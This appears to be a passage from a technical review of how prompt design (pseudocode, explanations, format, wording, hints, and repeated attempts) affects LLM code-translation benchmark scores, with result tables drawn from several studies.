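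A description can also be wrong. One Python line in the study updates a running total. It adds the next number if that number is no larger than the total, and otherwise restarts the total from that number. The larger Qwen model described the line as taking the maximum of the old total and the old total plus the next number. With a total of 3 and a next number of 5, the Python line gives 5, but the description gives 8. The model translated the line correctly when asked directly, since it could copy the expression without understanding its purpose.

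Having the source in the prompt didn't prevent this error. The prompt tells the model to rely mainly on the pseudocode and consult the source only for missing details, but a wrong description doesn't look incomplete. A prompt that includes the source can therefore still direct the model away from it, which may be one reason why pseudocode with the source gained so little. Tang and colleagues gave no such order of priority.

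The errors recorded in *CodeTransBenchmark* show the loss on a larger scale. The study tests eight open models, compressed to save memory, on local hardware. They translate Go, Java and Python programs into one another's languages and into C# and Rust. The programs come from CodeNet, AVATAR and a new set of 14 hand-written tasks. The models get one attempt at each translation, and the software sorts failures into programs that didn't compile, crashed or gave the wrong output.

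A preliminary test on CodeNet and AVATAR compared four prompts to choose one for the main experiment. The via-text prompt, which had the model translate from a description alone, scored 12.66% on Dolphin-Mistral, a further-trained version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The best prompt, a direct one that shows the model how to format its answer, scored 22.66%. A direct prompt without the formatting example, which is closer in wording to the via-text prompt, scored 21.67%, so the formatting example accounts for only about 1 point of the 10-point gap.

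On standard Mistral, the via-text prompt scored 4.81% and the best direct prompt 8.53%. The researchers then dropped the via-text prompt, so they never tried it on Codestral, by far their strongest model. A stronger model might have lost less with the via-text prompt, as the larger Qwen model did.

The breakdown for Dolphin-Mistral covers all three datasets, which changes the success rates slightly:

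| Result | Best direct prompt | Description alone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22.7% | 12.6% |
| Did not compile | 46.1% | 41.9% |
| Crashed or timed out | 16.1% | 20.1% |
| Ran but gave wrong output | 15.1% | 25.5% |

Translating from a description instead of the source produced slightly fewer programs that failed to compile. About 38% of programs ran to the end under either prompt, but the share of these with wrong output rose from 40% with the source to 67% with the description. Without the source, a model is less likely to copy syntax that the new language doesn't allow but more likely to write a valid program that behaves differently from the original, as one would expect if descriptions leave out details of behaviour.

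### Better descriptions

If poor descriptions cause the losses, better ones should reduce them. Chen, Xu and colleagues tested this by having DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, write the pseudocode for all five translators. With the source still hidden, the average score rose from 86.3% to 93.4% on easy tasks, from 73.9% to 83.9% on medium ones and from 51.9% to 63.4% on hard ones. All three scores are slightly higher than those for direct translation.

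The smaller Qwen model gained the most. Its score on hard tasks rose from 32.9% with its own pseudocode to 53.9% with DeepSeek-R1's, almost exactly its score for direct translation. Most of its earlier shortfall therefore came from misreading the source or describing it badly.

The comparison with direct translation is no longer even, however, because a second model, DeepSeek-R1, reads the source program and may work out difficult steps that the translator would have got wrong. The study doesn't include DeepSeek-R1's own translations, so it can't show whether having it write pseudocode for a weaker model is better than having it translate the program itself.

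Adding the source to the better pseudocode raised scores by a further 2.5 points on easy tasks, 4.4 on medium ones and 6.8 on hard ones. Even the good descriptions seem to have left out something the translators could use.

Asking a model for more detail doesn't reliably close the gap either. *Specification-Driven Code Translation Powered by Large Language Models* reports tests of GPT-4 and two open code models on 29 language pairs, using a prompt that asked for pseudocode complete enough to reproduce the source program. Translating from the source alone gave the best average results. Pseudocode alone brought no improvement, and adding it to the source helped for programs in Python and C++ but not overall. The researchers blame missing edge cases and ambiguous wording, the same faults that Chen, Xu and colleagues found.

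### Why a mix of prompts does best

The highest scores in the pseudocode study came from splitting the ten attempts between two prompts. Five direct attempts plus five that used both the pseudocode and the source scored higher than ten direct attempts, by 3.8 points on easy tasks, 6.2 on medium ones and 8.5 on hard ones. Chen, Xu and colleagues report larger percentages for this comparison because they give relative gains.

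Pseudocode alone was almost as useful in a mix of prompts, although it scored 10 points lower than direct translation on hard tasks when used for all ten attempts. A weaker prompt can raise the total score if it succeeds on programs where the stronger one keeps failing.

To see why, suppose that a direct attempt at a particular program succeeds with probability p and a pseudocode attempt with probability q. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is

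- (1 − p)¹⁰ for ten direct attempts,
- (1 − q)¹⁰ for ten pseudocode attempts,
- (1 − p)⁵ × (1 − q)⁵ for five of each.

The last quantity is the geometric mean of the first two, the square root of their product. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average, so the mix does at least as well as the two prompts do on average. The mix can beat both prompts if they fail on different programs.

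Suppose direct translation succeeds half the time on program A and never on program B, while pseudocode-based translation succeeds half the time on B and never on A. Ten direct attempts will almost certainly solve A but never B, for an average of about 50% across the two programs. Ten pseudocode attempts give the same average. With five attempts of each kind, each program has a 97% chance of being solved at least once.

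The study's low temperature, 0.2, probably strengthened this effect. A low temperature makes repeated answers to the same prompt similar, so the sixth direct attempt is likely to contain the same mistake as the first five. Switching prompts gives the model a different starting point.

The advantage depends on having several attempts and a way to recognise the correct one. With a single attempt, choosing between the two prompts at random gives a score halfway between their individual scores. Chen, Xu and colleagues argue that several attempts are realistic in code translation, because a developer can run the old program and each translation on the same inputs and discard any translation whose outputs differ.

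Some of the gain might come from using a second prompt of any kind. Chen, Xu and colleagues tested one alternative, having the model first translate the program into a third programming language and then into the target. For the larger Qwen model, mixing direct translation with pseudocode beat mixing it with the third language in 109 of 120 comparisons and lost the other 11 by less than 1%. Pseudocode therefore seems to add something beyond the benefit of having a second prompt. But they didn't test mixing two differently worded direct prompts, which would show how much of the gain comes from varying the request.

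### A pipeline that gains without the source

In *Algorithm-Based Pipeline for Reliable and Intent-Preserving Code Translation with LLMs*, Dipto, Mondal and Roy (2026) had models write a detailed algorithm from the source program, then write the target program from that algorithm without seeing the source. They tested five models on 899 programs from AVATAR and CodeNet, translating between Python and Java in both directions. Direct translation succeeded in 67.7% of cases (3,043 of 4,495), and the algorithm-based pipeline succeeded in 78.5% (3,530).

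In Tai and colleagues' study, the algorithm prompt asks for much more than the summary prompt. The model has to trace the order of execution, the handling of input and output, the data types and the exact conditions. In one example, a Java program reads two numbers and then two lists. The Python version translated directly from it assumes all the input is on one line, builds lists that are too short and crashes. The algorithm specifies how many values to read and in what order, and the Python program written from it works.

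Adding up the results for each model shows how uneven the improvement was:

| Model | Direct | Through an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 71% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 69% | 81% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 71% | 70% |

The types of failure suggest that part of the gain came from the wording of the prompts. Failures to start the program or find its components fell from 231 to 28, and errors in the required structure of the code fell from 116 to 28. These two declines account for 291 of the total drop of 487 failures. Llama 4 Maverick produced 174 of the 231 start-up failures, all but one when translating from Python to Java.

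The direct prompt tells the model to preserve the names and structure of the source. This is risky when translating Python to Java, because Java code must sit inside a class and a program needs a main method to start, while Python requires neither. The second prompt in the algorithm-based pipeline instead asks for complete, executable code with the necessary imports, and tells the model to make sure it compiles and runs. Adding the same request to the direct prompt might have prevented many of the start-up failures without any algorithm.

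The wording can't easily explain everything. When the algorithm replaced the direct prompt, the number of programs that ran but gave wrong output fell from 231 to 114 for Java to Python and barely changed for Python to Java, going from 219 to 225. A detailed algorithm evidently doesn't have to increase wrong outputs the way the via-text prompt did in *CodeTransBenchmark*. There were still signs of lost information, as failures to match types or choose the right version of a function rose from 9 to 17, and failures involving missing values or invalid references rose from 80 to 90.

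Dipto and colleagues also mention rejecting algorithms that weren't specific enough, a quality check that direct translation didn't have. They didn't run the second prompt with the source included, or a direct prompt that asked for complete, executable code. Without those tests, the 10.8-point gain doesn't show that the algorithm alone caused the improvement or that hiding the source helps.

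## What in the added text raises the score

Tang and colleagues tested explanations that described a different program from the one being translated. On average across four languages, more than half of the gain in score remained. Explanations may therefore help in ways other than improving the model's understanding of the program. They also add text before the translation, nudge the model towards a certain kind of answer and can make one attempt differ from the next, and any of these might raise the score.

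### Four possible reasons

If an explanation raises the score by helping the model understand the code, it must supply something the model would otherwise get wrong, such as the loop bound in the largest-divisor function. A correct explanation should then raise the score much more than an irrelevant one, and a plausible but wrong one should lower it.

The added text may also raise the score by giving the model more computation. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of work per token, so any text between the source program and the translation lets it compute more before it answers. If this explains the gain, length should matter more than content. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) shows that even meaningless filler can help. On questions that involve adding two recalled numbers, 50 dots between question and answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and filler made of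 counting tokens raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler before the question didn't help. These answers are very short, though. A model writing a whole function already has many tokens to compute with, so extra text may help it less.

The explanation may also affect the form of the answer. A model that can translate a program may still return a stub or leave out something the compiler needs, and a competent-looking explanation of any program might steer it towards a complete function. A worked example should have the same effect, which would explain why explanations added little for GPT-3.5 once the prompt contained examples.

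Finally, different explanations may lead to different programs. Like mixing direct and pseudocode prompts, this variety can raise pass@10 but not pass@1, so it can't explain the main gain of 5.6 points. Tang and colleagues did get a higher pass@10 from 20 explanations with one translation each than from 20 translations of one explanation.

### Damaged and irrelevant explanations

To separate these effects, Tang and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove or alter one part of a method. They had GPT-3.5 translate Python programs into Java, PHP, Swift and Racket with no worked examples in the prompt. Explanations had helped a lot in these four languages. The table shows the change in points from direct translation.

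| Explanation in the prompt | Java | PHP | Swift | Racket | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 6.9 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Names replaced by placeholders | 3.8 | 9.3 | 7.9 | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| Sentences shuffled | 5.1 | 7.9 | 4.5 | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| Half the sentences deleted | 5.6 | 7.2 | 4.0 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Half the words deleted | 0.1 | 3.3 | −1.1 | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| From a random other program | 3.8 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
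| From a similar program | −0.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 1.7 |
| Empty | −1.5 | −54.1 | −10.0 | 3.0 | −15.7 |

An explanation of a random other program, which contains no information about the program to be translated, still produced between 51% and 71% of the gain. The correct explanation scored only 2.5 to 4.9 points higher than the random one, or 1.4 to 3.7 points higher when the explanations were line-by-line. These differences may overstate the value of a correct description, because some of the difference could come from the irrelevant explanation making translations worse.

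However, the model did use the content of the explanations. A keyword search chose the similar programs by finding the closest match in HumanEval. It matched a function that checks round brackets with one that checks angle brackets, and the Fibonacci function with a variant that adds the previous three numbers instead of two. With explanations of these near-matches, almost the whole gain disappeared in Java and Racket. Apparently a model can disregard a description of a clearly different program but is misled by one that is nearly correct.

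Extra computation doesn't explain this pattern well. Deleting half the sentences and deleting half the words both remove about half of the text, but the average gain was 6.0 points with half the sentences deleted and only 2.0 with half the words deleted. Line-by-line explanations scored about the same as short ones despite being about three times as long. Tang and colleagues didn't test neutral filler of the same length, so computation could still account for part of the gain from random explanations.

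In three of the four languages, fluent text about the wrong program helped more than broken text about the right one. This fits the idea that an explanation sets the form of the answer. Smaller differences in the table are less reliable. For example, in Java and Racket, deleting half the sentences gave higher scores than deleting a quarter, probably by chance.

Tests with placeholders such as `FUNC_0` and `VAR_1` showed that the benefit of explanations mostly doesn't come from pointing to particular names in the code. When the programs to be translated also had placeholders, the direct score for Swift fell from 64.4% to 50.9%, but a short explanation raised it to 72.2%.

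One function in this test turns a string into a palindrome. For "cata", it finds that "ata" already reads the same both ways and adds a "c" at the end. With the name `make_palindrome` visible, GPT-3.5 gave a muddled account in which the function appends the reverse of the string's suffix. Without the name, it described the steps correctly. Informative names may lead a model to infer what a program does from the names rather than from the code.

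Errors in an explanation can carry over into the translation, as they did with pseudocode. One Python function returns the word with the most distinct characters, using a minus sign to sort the largest count first. A line-by-line explanation described it as looking for the fewest, and the translation left out the minus sign. *Revisiting the Role of Natural Language Code Comments in Code Translation* reports a case in which an accurate description also caused an error. CodeLlama correctly translated a Java program that prints a pattern of zeros and ones directly. After a GPT model added comments that called the pattern a "grid", CodeLlama's C++ version declared an array named `grid` with 100 rows and 100 columns, and crashed on larger inputs.

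### Why an empty explanation broke PHP

GPT-3.5 scored 68.4% in PHP with the direct prompt and about 14% with a prompt that had an empty explanation section. Both prompts included the source program, so it is very unlikely that the score fell because the model stopped understanding the program.

Tang and colleagues don't explain the collapse, but their appendix has some clues. They label an answer "unhelpful" if it consists only of comments such as "TODO" or "Your Code Here". Explanations made these answers much less common. In another experiment, they placed a PHP version of the program between the Python source and the final translation. When they deliberately used wrong PHP versions, 41.7% of the Java answers and 62% of the Racket answers were unhelpful. There were no unhelpful answers when they used wrong Racket versions instead. GPT-3.5's failed PHP translations therefore seem to have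 included many stubs, which it then copied into the next language. A blank explanation section may also have made it more likely to leave the program blank.

Extraction could have made the problem worse. The PHP rule ends the answer at any line that starts with a comment mark, so it would discard code after an unindented comment. But the Racket rule does the same, and the Racket score rose by 3 points with an empty explanation. Checking the saved answers would show how many PHP failures were stubs.

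Whatever the exact cause, the form of the prompt affected the score far more here than understanding did. Filling the empty section with an explanation of a random program raised the score by 2 points in Racket, 5 in Java, 13 in Swift and 60 in PHP. An empty section is also a bad baseline, because a correct explanation would appear to add almost 63 points in PHP when compared with it.

Worked examples point the same way. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a single example whose translation was either correct or wrong:

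| Prompt | Java | PHP | Perl | Racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no example | 76.0% | 68.4% | 58.3% | 31.3% |
| One example, wrong translation | 78.4% | 75.0% | 67.2% | 40.8% |
| One example, correct translation | 82.1% | 78.5% | 70.1% | 41.7% |
| Short explanation, no example | 82.9% | 77.0% | 68.2% | 41.3% |

On average, the wrong example raised the score about 70% as much as the correct one. It still showed the model a finished function in the target language, which seems to account for most of the gain. A short explanation had about the same effect as one correct example.

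The types of error fit this account too. Without worked examples, explanations reduced stubs, type errors and calls to functions that don't exist, but not the overall number of semantic errors, which are mostly programs that run and give wrong output. Tang and colleagues suggest that some programs with repaired syntax went on to fail the tests, which would hide an improvement. But with four examples and the most detailed explanations, 12 Java translations still gave wrong output even though all 12 explanations were correct.

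Models newer than GPT-3.5 probably write fewer stubs, in which case the benefit from fixing the form of the answer would be smaller today.

### Choosing among 20 explanations

If some explanations are much better than others, choosing the best one could raise the score further. In the Python-to-Java test with 20 short explanations per program, choosing one at random scored 83.0%, while choosing the best one after seeing the test results scored 93.7%.

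Most of that 10.7-point difference probably doesn't come from better explanations. Each explanation had only one translation, so the "best" explanation was one whose translation had passed. The 93.7% is therefore the share of programs that the model solved at least once in 20 attempts. Suppose every explanation of a program is equally good and each translation has a 10% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, so choosing in hindsight would appear to raise the score from 10% to 88%.

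The pass@10 results give a rough estimate of the inflation. When all the Java translations followed the same explanation, the score rose from 82.9% for one attempt to 88.6% for ten. Repeated attempts alone account for at least 5.7 points of the 10.7-point gain, and 20 attempts would account for more. In Racket, hindsight raised the score by 29 points, from 41.1% to 70.2%, while ten attempts with one explanation raised it by 17.

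A fair test chooses an explanation without looking at the results and then generates new translations from it. Tang and colleagues tried several rules for choosing the explanation. The best rule for short explanations used another model, CodeGen2, to estimate how well each explanation and program predicted each other. In Java, it scored 85.4% on both the original translations and 20 new ones. In Racket, it scored 43.5% on the original translations and 40.7% on the new ones, slightly below a random choice. The researchers couldn't tell good explanations from bad ones by reading them.

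One of the explanations that the rule chose correctly ends with a complete Java version of the function. All 20 translations based on it passed, but the model had in effect already written a draft. Removing the parts about Java left the score for short explanations at 82.9%, so such drafts don't explain the average gain. Still, they raise the question of whether a model would gain as much from a second attempt as from an explanation.

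### Asking for a second attempt

Wu, Aycock and Monz (2025), in *Please Translate Again*, tested this for translation between human languages. An earlier method had the model imitate a professional translator by making notes on idioms and other difficulties, writing a draft, refining it and proofreading the result. The paper compared that method with asking for a translation and then asking the model to translate the text again "to make it better". The tests used 960 English passages, translated into eight languages, and 221 longer documents made by combining those passages.

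These are average scores on COMET-22, an automatic measure of translation quality:

| Procedure | GPT-4o-mini, passages | GPT-4o-mini, documents | Gemini 2.0 Flash, passages | Gemini 2.0 Flash, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct translation | 83.11 | 81.67 | 84.44 | 83.35 |
| Notes, then draft | 83.20 | 81.86 | 84.06 | 83.56 |
| All four steps | 84.09 | 83.52 | 84.32 | 84.93 |
| Direct, then again | 84.16 | 83.76 | 84.32 | 84.89 |

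The notes, the closest equivalent to explaining a program first, made little difference on their own. Most of the improvement came from revising a draft. For GPT-4o-mini, one more attempt scored higher than all four steps. For Gemini, the two methods were about equal, and on the shorter passages neither beat a single direct translation.

Wu and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether differences between the translations with and without notes could be traced to the notes. It judged that many could, about as often for translations that got worse as for those that improved. As with the explanations of similar programs, the model followed the added text whether or not it helped.

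The result may not apply to code, because one wrong loop bound can make a program fail every test, while a slightly clumsy sentence lowers a COMET score by only a fraction of a point. But the experiment includes a control that the code-translation studies lack, in which the extra effort goes into another attempt instead of an explanation.

### Comparing prompts at equal cost

Explaining a program briefly before translating it takes roughly two and a half times as many generated tokens as translating it directly, assuming the explanation is about one and a half times as long as the source program and the translation is about as long as the source. Explaining it line by line takes about six times as many. One attempt with a short explanation should therefore be compared with two or three direct attempts, at least where a developer can check each translation against the original program's output.

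The GPT-3.5 averages are not enough to tell whether one attempt with a short explanation beats two or three direct attempts. Without worked examples, the explained attempt scored 68.1%, while the direct prompt scored 62.5% with one attempt and 71.7% with ten. Pass@2 and pass@3 can be calculated from the existing 20 direct answers per program. The comparison would favour explanations more if each explanation were reused for several attempts or target languages, as Tang and colleagues did.

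A fuller experiment would also include three other conditions. Neutral filler as long as the explanation would measure the effect of extra computation, an explanation of a random program would measure the effect of form, and a second translation written with the first in context would measure the effect of redrafting. Every version would need the same target signature, worked examples and extraction rule.

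*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested small open models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics questions. It compared seven prompting methods with repeated sampling, which takes the most common of several answers, using the same total number of generated tokens. No method did reliably better than repeated sampling in any of the 36 comparisons, and methods did reliably worse in ten, all of which involved a model inspecting its own output. Planning before solving, which is closer to explaining a program before translating it, did about as well as repeated sampling. Voting is harder with programs, because two correct programs rarely have the same text, but an evaluator could group them by their outputs.

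Studies of writing code from a description have also started to count tokens, and their results conflict. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared up to five rounds of repair with five independent answers on HumanEval. Repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens, and for the three stronger models it matched or beat the independent answers. However, the repair prompts contained error messages, so the models had new information as well as another attempt.

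*CangjieBench* (2026), which tests a programming language with little training data, got better results from repeated sampling than from a coding agent. Given a syntax guide and ten attempts at each HumanEval task, Qwen3-Coder solved 64% of the tasks at least once. A coding agent built on the same model solved 25% and used eight times as many tokens, but it had only one attempt at each task.

No study of code translation appears to have matched the number of tokens in this way. The pseudocode study by Chen, Xu and colleagues comes closest because it allows ten attempts for every procedure, but an attempt that includes pseudocode generates more text than a direct one. *InterTrans* (2024) translates through other programming languages, with up to 85 attempts per program, and compares the result with ten direct attempts. On the TransCoder test set, this method raised the score of Magicoder,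 an open code model, from 59.5% to 90.8%. But ten direct attempts scored the same as one, which suggests that the ten answers hardly varied and were a weak baseline.

Sampling repeatedly from an unchanged prompt is sometimes a better source of variety than changing the prompt. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) compared ordinary repeated sampling on HumanEval with adding typos to the prompt or splitting its text into different tokens. Ordinary sampling worked best for the same number of prompt tokens.

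Extra attempts can make a harmful change look useful. In *Revisiting the Role of Natural Language Code Comments in Code Translation*, StarCoder translated 41 of 200 C programs into Go without comments, 39 when every program had comments from DeepSeek-Coder, and only 31 when every program had comments from GPT-4o-mini. The paper then proposes trying each program without comments first and retrying only the failures, with DeepSeek-Coder's comments and then GPT-4o-mini's. This procedure solved 69 programs, a gain of 68%, but it also gave StarCoder up to two more tries at each program. Measuring how much the comments contributed would require a comparison in which StarCoder gets the same extra tries without comments, at a temperature high enough for its answers to differ.

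## Experiments that change only layout, wording or hints

Asking a model to explain a program or revise a draft makes it write more before its final answer. In other experiments, researchers ask for a direct translation and change only the layout, wording or hints in the prompt. Some of these changes give the model new information and others don't, so equal changes in score can have different causes.

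### Format and information

Strictly speaking, a model is sensitive to format if its score changes between two prompts that contain the same information. Turning a paragraph of instructions into a list with headings adds almost no information that could help with the translation, but adding the target signature gives the model the function name and arguments that the tests use.

| Change to the prompt | Information it adds |
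|---|---|
| Plain text, Markdown, YAML or JSON | Almost none |
| A paraphrase, or the same request in another human language | None, if the meaning stays the same |
| Target signature | The name and arguments that the tests expect |
| Library imports | Part of a working solution |
| Detailed rules | What the evaluator wants kept, changed or returned |
| Worked examples | The style of the expected answers, among other things |

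If the score drops when only the layout changes, the lower score understates what the model can do. When a hint raises the score, the first prompt may have left out something the tests required.

### One prompt in four layouts

*Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) compared plain text with Markdown, which marks headings with symbols, and with YAML and JSON, two notations for labelled data. Each prompt had the same five parts: a persona for the model, instructions, examples, a description of the output format and the user's request. The study tested two versions of GPT-3.5 and two of GPT-4. Here is a translation request, with invented wording, in two of these layouts. The words in curly brackets are placeholders for text that the evaluator fills in.

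Plain text:

```text
You are an expert programmer. Translate the Java code into C#.
{examples} Return only the C# code. {Java program}
```

JSON:

```text
{
  "Persona": "You are an expert programmer.",
  "Instructions": "Translate the Java code into C#.",
  "Examples": "{examples}",
  "Output format": "Return only the C# code."
}
{
  "User ask": "{Java program}"
}
```

He et al. meant to change only the layout, but the prompts they print for another task, finding names in financial documents, also differ in content. The plain-text version describes the answer format before asking for reasoning, while the Markdown version describes it afterwards. The YAML version leaves out the instruction for documents that contain no names. If the translation prompts differ in similar ways, layout may not be the only cause of the gaps in their scores.

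The translation tests used 1,000 matching Java and C# functions from CodeXGLUE, a collection of code benchmarks. They also used 164 Java programs from HumanEval-X, which the models had to translate into Python. The two GPT-3.5 versions scored almost the same, so the table shows only one. The labels of the two GPT-4 versions are reversed between the paper's summary and its detailed results, so they appear here as A and B.

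| Translation and model | Plain text | Markdown | YAML | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java to C#, GPT-3.5 | 66.5 | 78.1 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| Java to C#, GPT-4 A | 67.2 | 74.2 | 70.8 | 74.2 |
| Java to C#, GPT-4 B | 68.2 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 76.9 |
| C# to Java, GPT-3.5 | 68.8 | 76.2 | 75.5 | 77.5 |
| C# to Java, GPT-4 A | 67.9 | 74.8 | 72.1 | 75.0 |
| C# to Java, GPT-4 B | 68.1 | 80.4 | 78.5 | 83.1 |
| Java to Python, GPT-3.5 | 63.0 | 69.8 | 69.1 | 68.9 |
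| Java to Python, GPT-4 A | 65.0 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 72.3 |
| Java to Python, GPT-4 B | 63.9 | 71.7 | 71.4 | 72.4 |

These numbers are BLEU scores, not pass rates. He et al. didn't run the translated programs, although HumanEval-X comes with tests, so a rise from 66.5 to 78.4 doesn't show that more programs worked.

No translation result in the paper shows a gap as large as the "up to 40%" variation that the abstract reports for GPT-3.5 in a code translation task. GPT-3.5's widest gap was in translating Java to C#, where the best layout scored 11.9 points, or 18%, above the worst. The abstract also says that larger models such as GPT-4 are more robust, but the widest gap in the table is for a GPT-4 version, whose best layout scored 15 points, or 22%, above its worst when translating C# to Java.

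Plain text scored lowest in every row, 7 to 15 points below the best layout. Scores for Markdown, YAML and JSON were never more than 5 points apart, and in six of the nine rows they were within about 2 points. Most of the effect therefore comes from having labelled sections rather than from the choice among these three formats.

One possible reason is that labels mark where the examples end and the task begins. They may also lead the model to imitate the examples more closely, which would raise its output's overlap with references written in the same style. He et al. don't test either explanation.

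The layout even changed the models' ranking. In Java-to-C# translation, GPT-3.5 ranked last of the three with plain text, by less than 2 points, and first with JSON. GPT-3.5 probably beat GPT-4 with JSON because its wording happened to be closer to the references, not because it translated better.

### Reasoning without a program

He and colleagues did run the code in another experiment, on the original HumanEval task of writing Python functions. These are pass rates for a single attempt:

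| Model | Plain text | Markdown | YAML | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 40.2% | 54.3% | 42.7% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 76.2% | 75.6% | 68.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 preview | 82.9% | 86.6% | 85.4% | 86.6% |

The June version of GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 36 points with plain text but trailed it by 38 with JSON. When He and colleagues read its JSON answers, they found that it had usually written out its reasoning and then stopped without producing any code, which the other models didn't do. The researchers suspect a connection with the "laziness" that OpenAI later said it had fixed in a newer GPT-4 model.

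The 22% pass rate correctly measures how often that prompt produced a working program, but it badly understates the model's programming ability, since the same model solved 76% of the same problems when asked in plain text. The pass rate alone doesn't show whether a failure was an empty answer or a faulty program.

The newer GPT-4 version's score hardly changed with the layout. Its best and worst scores differed by six problems out of 164, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The evidence for an effect is even weaker than that p-value implies, because the test compared the highest of four scores with the lowest, which makes a significant result more likely than comparing two layouts chosen in advance.

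A layout that suits one model may not suit another. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, both GPT-3.5 versions did best with JSON and worst with Markdown, while both GPT-4 versions did the opposite. An evaluator who tunes the layout on one model and then uses it for all of them may unintentionally favour that model.

### Rewording the request

Few tests of prompt format in code translation run the programs and include models from 2025 or 2026. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) did both in *TREAT*, where they tested wording rather than layout. They took a direct prompt from the PolyHumanEval study and had GPT-4o write two paraphrases, which they checked by hand. They then used the three prompts to have 26 models translate programs between Python and Java. Average pass rates ranged from 49.6% for the smallest Llama 3.1 model to 97.9% for GPT-5.

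Most models kept the same rank under all three prompts, and none moved more than five places. A small change in score can move a model five places here, because six models averaged between 86.0% and 87.7%. Rankings were much less stable in some other tasks. Across code review and detecting security flaws, Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked as high as 3rd and as low as 18th, depending on the prompt.

Stable ranks don't rule out an effect on the scores, since a paraphrase that lowered every model's score by 3 points would leave the order unchanged. Gao and colleagues also used a second model to find the program whenever an answer didn't contain exactly one marked block of code. This protects the scores from changes in presentation that a simpler extraction rule might have counted as failures.

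*CodeTransBenchmark* likewise states that small changes in wording rarely matter as long as the meaning stays the same, but its experiment can't confirm this because the prompts it compares differ in content.

A harmless-looking phrase can change a prompt's meaning. In a code-generation case described by Gao and colleagues, one template contained the phrase "a {lang} script". With Java filled in, this became "a Java script", and several models wrote JavaScript. All those answers failed, however good the programs were. The template was unambiguous for Python, so it made these models look worse at Java than they were.

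Translating the request into another human language changes its wording more drastically. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Translation*, Aljagthami, Banabila and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 instructions in English and Arabic for translating between C++, Java, Python and C#. The translations scored 13% to 15% higher on CodeBLEU when the prompts were in English. CodeBLEU adds comparisons of syntax and data flow to BLEU, but neither metric involves running the code.

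That effect is surprisingly large, given that the short prompt is a single sentence and the program is the same in both cases. An Arabic request might, for example, lead a model to write Arabic comments, which would reduce overlap with an English reference without changing what the program does.

The scores also need checking. The sample has only 24 functions, and some results for different source languages are identical to two decimal places. DeepSeek-V3 got a BLEU score of 96.69 for translation into Java from each of Python, C++ and C#, and Gemini got 51.09 for translation into Python from both Java and C++. Separate translations would rarely produce such matches.

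For writing code from a description, there is better evidence that the human language of the prompt matters. Tokumasu, Kondo and colleagues (2026), in *A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts*, gave seven models programming problems in English, Japanese and Chinese and ran the resulting code. Across three problem sets, the gap between the best and worst language ranged from 2.7% to 15.6% for closed models such as GPT-4o, and from 3.6% to 6.6% for open models.

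Models often scored highest when problems were written in a language that the problems' source officially supports, and English was not always the best choice. When Tokumasu and colleagues translated problems from the Japanese contest site AtCoder into English, the open models' accuracy rose by a median of 3.2% and the closed models' fell by 5.3%.

The effect on code translation is probably smaller. In these experiments, the prompt describes the whole problem in human language, so a clumsy sentence can hide a condition the program must meet. In code translation, the source program specifies the behaviour, and the surrounding sentences are only instructions for translating it.

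### Hints about the target program

Tao and colleagues compared their four prompt templates on CodeLlama-13B, an open code model from Meta, and ran the translated code. All four prompts included two worked examples. The averages below cover 13 languages in each direction.

| Prompt | From Python | Into Python |
|---|---|---|
| Basic request | 63.5% | 82.5% |
| With target signature | 66.9% | 86.2% |
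| With library imports | 63.8% | 85.3% |
| Line by line | 61.7% | 79.5% |

The target signature was the most dependable hint. It raised the score in 25 of the 26 translation directions and left the Python-to-Rust score unchanged. A developer could supply the signature in practice, because Tao and colleagues derived it from the source program with simple conversion rules.

However, the signature didn't raise GPT-3.5's score for direct translation from C++ to Python in Tang and colleagues' test, probably because the model seldom got the name, arguments or types wrong there.

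The library hint had almost no effect on the average score for translations from Python because large gains and losses cancelled out. The score rose from 66.5% to 77.4% for C# and fell from 57.3% to 50.6% for Dart. The imports in the hint came from solutions that Tao and colleagues had written, so the prompt revealed part of an answer that a developer with an untranslated program wouldn't have. The imports may also have steered the model towards libraries it used badly.

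Asking for a line-by-line translation lowered the average in both directions. Scores fell by 10 points for Python to Kotlin and Rust to Python, but rose by almost 4 for Python to TypeScript. One compact Python line can require several lines in another language, so keeping to the original lines may produce awkward code. Tang and colleagues' line-by-line explanations avoided this problem because they described the source without restricting how the model arranged the new program.

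The paper reports an average of 63.46% for the basic prompt when translating from Python, and the same figure in another experiment for a prompt with the target signature but no worked examples. This may be a coincidence, but if someone mixed up the two results, part of the gain credited to the signature would really come from the examples.

### Longer instructions and examples

*CodeTransBenchmark* directly compares short and long prompts on four small open models. The minimal prompt comes from an earlier study, and the researchers ran it on only two of the models. The second prompt, adapted from Macedo and colleagues, gives the model a role, describes the task and specifies the output. The third adds a formatting example to the second.

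| Model | Minimal | Role and output rules | With formatting example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin-Mistral | 17.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% |
| Mistral | 7.0% | 7.6% | 8.5% |
| Mixtral | not tested | 22.2% | 23.0% |
| Dolphin-Phi-2 | not tested | 6.1% | 3.8% |

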